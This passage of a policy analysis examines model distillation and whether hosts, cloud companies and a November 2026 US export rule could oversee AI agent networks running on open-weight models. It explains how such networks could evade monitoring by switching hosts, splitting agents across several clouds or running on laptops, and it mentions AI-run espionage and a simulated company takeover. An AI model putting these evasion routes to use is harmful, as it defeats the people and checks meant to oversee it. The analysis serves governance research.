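The amount of text was large enough to matter. Lambert estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange. Distilling R1 takes only about 4 billion, according to Epoch AI. Lambert thought the larger amount could meaningfully improve a model's later training but doubted that it was crucial to the companies' success. On the same assumption, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to between 1.5 and 3.8 billion tokens. Lambert dismissed them as negligible, which isn't obvious, although DeepSeek had less to gain because it already had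 a strong reasoning model.

Suppose distillation divides the compute needed for a given ability by s, and a developer's effective compute, which includes gains in efficiency, grows by a factor of g each year. Losing distillation altogether would then set the developer back by roughly log s / log g years. With a threefold saving, the delay would be about eight months if effective compute grows fivefold a year, and just under six months if it grows tenfold. A developer that could still learn from other open models would lose less. If its saving fell from threefold to twofold, the delay would be two to three months.

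These growth rates are illustrations, but the difference between them matters for the coverage view. An extra eight months would more than double AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. Two months would help only defenders who already repair their systems quickly.

The strongest sceptical argument is that distillation mostly gets a model started. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a researcher at the AI company Zyphra argues that the big gains come from reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts rather than a teacher's. DeepSeek successfully trained one version of R1 this way without any borrowed reasoning to start from, though less efficiently. Chinese companies could also pay local experts to write examples, as American companies already do. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* likewise expects that losing distillation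 would cause only a temporary setback, mostly for independent labs without a large technology company's data.

Lambert agrees that distillation matters less as developers do more reinforcement learning. He thinks it is most useful when a model enters a field where American labs are far ahead, such as research-level physics. That is a good argument for access controls, because a dangerous ability that has just appeared in a closed model may be in such a field. Controls might then cause the longest delays for open models when defenders most need time.

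These writers all have some stake in the answer. Anthropic sells Claude, Zyphra distils other companies' models, and Lambert helped build Olmo 3. The direct test would be to train a leading open model twice, once with text from closed models and once without. None of these writers cites such an experiment.

### The lag after providers tightened access

In February 2026, Anthropic said that it had strengthened its checks on the kinds of account that distillers exploited most often, was sharing technical indicators with other labs, and was developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for distillation. The lag between open and closed models did not visibly widen afterwards. AISI's July estimate of the lag was shorter than its estimate for most of 2025. Over a longer period, Cloutier and colleagues find that open models have taken half as long to catch up with each new generation of closed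 ones.

The controls may still have had an effect. Models released in the summer could have learned from text their developers collected before February, and the lag might have shrunk faster without the new checks. Developers can also learn from several companies' models, not only Anthropic's.

The dispute over Kimi K3 is more awkward for anyone relying on these controls. If Kratsios is right, Moonshot distilled Anthropic's best model after Anthropic had tightened access, and stronger controls could help. They could not help if Moonshot is right that it built a model close to the frontier without copying anyone.

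The strongest control would be to keep the best models in-house or offer them only to selected customers. Epoch AI expects this would make it hard for others to keep up through distillation. But Lambert doubts any leading lab will give up its API soon, because the API is so basic to its business.

### Open models as teachers

Once an open model has an ability, other developers can use that model to teach it to their own. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its own model, Inkling. If Kimi had learned some of its skills from Claude, those skills could have reached Inkling without Thinking Machines sending Anthropic a request. An open model can also be a more useful teacher than a stronger closed one, because it allows on-policy distillation.

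One successful extraction is therefore enough to spread an ability, but not to keep open models close to the frontier. Each time closed models gain a new ability, open developers have to extract that one too or train for it themselves. Access controls can make extraction harder, but they don't affect developers who train for the ability themselves.

Distillation may also make open models work less well together in a network. Lee, Zhou and colleagues warn in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* that it can make models more alike and less able to handle complex or new tasks. If models from several developers learned from the same teacher, they are more likely to make the same mistakes, and a vote among them will catch fewer errors.

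## Could hosts and cloud companies oversee networks that run on open models?

Hosts and cloud companies could oversee some of these networks, but less effectively than a closed model's provider can. A network that runs on an open model may still need someone else's computers, and their owner can refuse service. But the operator can then run the same weights through another company, and a network on its operator's own hardware doesn't need a host or cloud company.

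### How much memory a network needs

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold the model's parameters in memory. The minimum is easy to calculate:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* reports that more than thirty laptops due in autumn 2026 would use a new Nvidia chip with up to 128 gigabytes (GB) of memory. Operators often compress a model to 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, which usually makes it less accurate. At that compression, a model with 120 billion parameters needs about 60 GB and would fit in 128 GB of memory. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need about 1,400 GB, or about eleven times that memory.

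| Open-weight model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Fits in 128 GB? |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 20 billion | 10 GB | Yes |
| Gemma 4 26B | 26 billion | 13 GB | Yes |
| A model of 120 billion parameters | 120 billion | 60 GB | Yes |
| Inkling, smaller version | 276 billion | 138 GB | No |
| Inkling | 975 billion | 488 GB | No |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | No |

Adding an agent takes less memory than adding a model, because agents that use the same model can share one copy of its parameters. Each agent needs extra memory only for its context, the text it is working from. A 128 GB laptop running the 120-billion-parameter model has 68 GB left. If other software took 8 GB and each agent's context took 2 GB, the laptop could keep 30 agents active at once, or more if they took turns. The agents would be slow because they would share one processor.

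A network that follows a known procedure and checks each step may need no model larger than gpt-oss-20B or Gemma 4 26B. Some useful networks would therefore fit on a laptop.

A network that needs Kimi K3, which took over AISI's small simulated company, requires much more hardware. The model's parameters alone would fill 18 of Nvidia's H100s, a common data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory. An operator could use three servers with eight chips each, which would leave 520 GB for the agents' contexts. Atlantic Council points out that a company can buy or lease servers for its own premises and run the largest open models there. A government or a rich criminal group can do the same. Most others would rent the machines, or pay a host that already runs the model and charges by the token.

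| Where the models run | Who else is involved | What that company can normally see | What the operator does if refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's own hardware | Nobody, after the download | Nothing | Not applicable |
| Rented machines | A cloud company | Who pays, which machines they use and how hard the machines work | Moves the weights to other machines |
| A hosted interface | A host, and sometimes a router | Prompts and answers, unless the service is designed to hide them | Switches to another host |

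Hosts and cloud companies therefore have the most influence over the networks that need the strongest open models. That influence is useful because those networks are probably the most dangerous, but it does little against a patient attacker who can manage with a small model.

### Hosts, routers and repositories

A host that serves an open model receives the network's prompts and sends back the answers. If it monitors this traffic, it could notice an attack much as Anthropic noticed the espionage campaign run on Claude. Some developers, including DeepSeek, host their own open models, so the AI Act's duties on providers apply to these hosts if they supply the EU.

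A router may look at less information. Records without prompts, like those behind the study of OpenRouter's traffic, could reveal a sudden surge in traffic from one account, but not what the agents were doing. Customers can also bypass a router that refuses them by going straight to the host.

A host's refusal is weak mainly because other hosts can offer an identical model. If ten companies host the same model, and each independently has a 90% chance of recognising and refusing a particular criminal, the chance that all ten refuse is about 35%. The criminal needs only one to accept. A single host is therefore rarely a hub, but the hosts together could be one if they told each other whom they had refused, or if there were very few of them.

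*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes the supply of computing power as concentrated, but it is referring to companies that can supply tens of thousands of chips for training. A company needs only about 24 H100s to serve Kimi K3, so many smaller companies could enter the market. Large clouds may host open models too. Atlantic Council reports that Microsoft was considering DeepSeek V4, hosted on Azure, as a cheaper model for one of its agents. Even if a few large hosts end up with most of the ordinary business, overseeing them would not cover every network, because a criminal can use a small host.

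Repositories have even less control, and the AI Act's duties on model providers do not apply to them. A repository such as Hugging Face can record a download but cannot see how anyone uses the model afterwards. It can remove a file, but people who already have a copy can upload it elsewhere. The best time for it to act is before the first download, when it could hold a new model back for testing, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

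Catalogues and app stores can also withhold software, but they may do so for reasons unrelated to agent networks. Microsoft's Foundry Local, which developers use to put models inside their apps, lists models small enough to distribute to users, and a listing is not an endorsement. In 2025, Germany's data protection authority asked Apple and Google to remove DeepSeek's app because it sent users' data to China. Removing the app would not affect copies of DeepSeek's weights on private machines, which send no data to DeepSeek.

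### The proposal to govern through the cloud

Heim and colleagues want governments to use cloud companies as intermediaries in regulating AI, much as they use banks to detect money laundering. The companies would protect models from theft, record how much computing power each customer uses, verify what customers tell them, and cut off customers who break the rules.

Cloud companies could do much of this oversight without access to a customer's data. They already collect names, payment details and internet addresses, and they know how many chips each customer uses and for how long. A customer can fake some identity details but can hardly alter the billing record. To estimate how much computation a customer has done, the company can multiply the number of chips by their speed, the hours of use and an assumed utilisation rate. It can use power consumption and the traffic between chips to judge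 whether the customer is training a model or running one.

The proposal works best for training, because training a frontier model takes so many chips. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 operations needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, and very few customers rent that many. Somebody running a network on 24 H100s uses 1/2,500 as many and looks like any other small business.

An agent network is also much easier to split among several clouds than a training run. Heim and colleagues think hiding a training run this way would be very difficult, because large runs need chips in the same place, and a developer of a next-generation model might need more than ten suppliers to stay below a well-chosen threshold at each one. Agents only exchange messages, so an operator could run one on each of ten clouds with little disadvantage beyond a delay of a fraction of a second per message.

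Automated classification would not solve this. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that could use technical data from chips to tell apart AI workloads of ten different designs with 95% accuracy, but they warn that a 5% error rate may be too high for real use. If one customer in a thousand runs a criminal network, and a classifier is right about 95% of criminals and 95% of everyone else, only about 2% of the customers it flags would be criminals. Identifying criminal networks is also harder than telling designs apart, because a criminal's network and a security company's may run the same model in the same way.

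Cloud companies can already close a customer's account, but Heim and colleagues found that these companies cannot currently block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. If a government banned a dangerous open model, a cloud company could not rely on usage patterns alone to find the customers running it.

These limits come mostly from the proposal's scope. Heim and colleagues wrote about frontier-scale computing and deliberately left out services that offer ready-made models, though they note that the same four roles could help if governments wanted to regulate those services. The narrow scope also makes privacy easier to protect, because the scheme would examine only a few large companies. Extending it to everyone who rents 24 chips would bring in far more customers, including individuals, who have stronger rights than companies under European data protection law.

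### Four obstacles to watching agents in use

Goemans and colleagues consider how cloud companies could oversee models already in use, which is closer to what agent networks would require. They suggest checking customers' identities, scanning some content for misuse, and watching for unusual patterns of computation.

The first obstacle is privacy law. Goemans and colleagues note that critics have said identity checks by cloud companies are incompatible with privacy rules. For a hosted model, Goemans and colleagues suggest software that keeps and inspects specific logs only when a precise filter detects a particular kind of misuse, such as work on a pathogen. They doubt that monitoring at the necessary scale would be legally and commercially viable.

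On rented hardware, the customer controls the software, and cloud companies generally promise not to look at customers' data without permission or a legal order. Confidential computing goes further by using chip features to hide the data even from the machine's owner. It might also help oversight, because a customer could use it to prove one fact about a workload, such as which model it runs, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues say that nobody has fully validated these techniques in commercial use. A criminal would have no reason to volunteer such a proof, so the cloud company would have to require one from every customer.

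Cloud companies would also find it difficult to coordinate. If each ran only one of a network's agents, they would have to compare customers to find the network, but they are competitors, and sharing customers' details may break contracts or competition law. They would also have to cooperate across borders, since an operator can rent machines in a country with weaker rules. Heim and colleagues suggest an international body modelled on the one that coordinates rules against money laundering, and perhaps limiting access to advanced chips to those who join.

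The last obstacle is telling misuse apart from ordinary heavy use. Searching for software flaws can take a lot of computation, so a spike in use might be a warning. But Goemans and colleagues are unsure whether the spike would be large enough to stand out. The repeated attempts at AISI's simulated attack cost roughly $1,000. An attacker who spent that much entirely on input tokens, at $0.15 per million, would get 6.7 billion tokens, or about 0.003% of what OpenRouter processed in one week of November 2026.

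Goemans and colleagues think the methods look most promising when combined. A host might inspect an account's logs only if a filter detects suspicious content, usage jumps at the same time, and the customer's verified business doesn't explain either. That seems workable for a hosted interface, but it would work much less well on rented machines, where the host usually has no content to filter.

### An identity check in force since November 2026

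At least one rule in force in December 2026 pushes data centres to check who their customers are. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued it to stop companies from avoiding chip export restrictions by renting computers in third countries. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

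A US export rule applies when a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A supplier that knows this needs a licence to supply the centre with advanced American chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the requirement also applies to data-centre operators that already have the chips. Those already providing significant computing power to such companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

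For the identity check, suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers include restricted companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS also expects suppliers to keep records of the centre's own checks. If the centre can't or won't answer, the law presumes that the supplier knows about the forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead.

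This rule would miss most dangerous agent networks. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which BIS calculates by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it about 15,800 units. The threshold therefore equals roughly 760 H100s, and a restricted company could run 31 copies of Kimi K3, with 24 chips each, without exceeding it. The rule also depends on where a customer is based, so a criminal in an unrestricted country can rent any number of chips.

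The rule may do more to slow the development of new open models. Chinese companies build the strongest ones, and any that train on rented American chips abroad could lose some of their computing power. But the rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale points out that BIS used to say its export rules didn't cover providing computing capacity, and that the agency had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. Congress had not passed that bill by 18 November.

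An earlier US proposal was closer to what oversight of hosts would need, though it left out domestic customers. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies and their foreign resellers identify all their foreign customers, however much computing power those customers used. According to Blank Rome's summary, the companies and resellers would also have had to report foreigners who trained large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the proposal as not enacted.

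### Does this rescue the coverage view?

A defender of the coverage view could argue that hosts can take over the oversight role from model providers. Every large network runs on someone's computers, and the owner can keep records and close accounts. If governments required hosts to check identities, look for misuse and share records of the customers they refuse, cutting off a criminal's access to a hosted open model might become almost as easy as cutting off access to a closed one.

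Anyone who makes that argument gives up the original claim that oversight of frontier models *already* covers what networks can do, because duties on hosts would be new. Most of those duties would fall on companies that did not develop the model and are not subject to frontier-model oversight. The American export rule does not fill this gap, because it was written for a different purpose. Current oversight covers only hosts that are developers serving their own models, and a network can switch to another host.

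New duties are still worth considering. They would probably work well for hosted interfaces and less well for rented machines. For private servers, Heim and colleagues mention a registry of advanced chips, which would at least show who bought them. Nothing comparable would be practical for laptops, and the models that fit on laptops are improving. Heim and colleagues warn that better hardware and software could reduce the need for data centres. The smaller version of Inkling is already only 10 GB too large for a 128 GB laptop.
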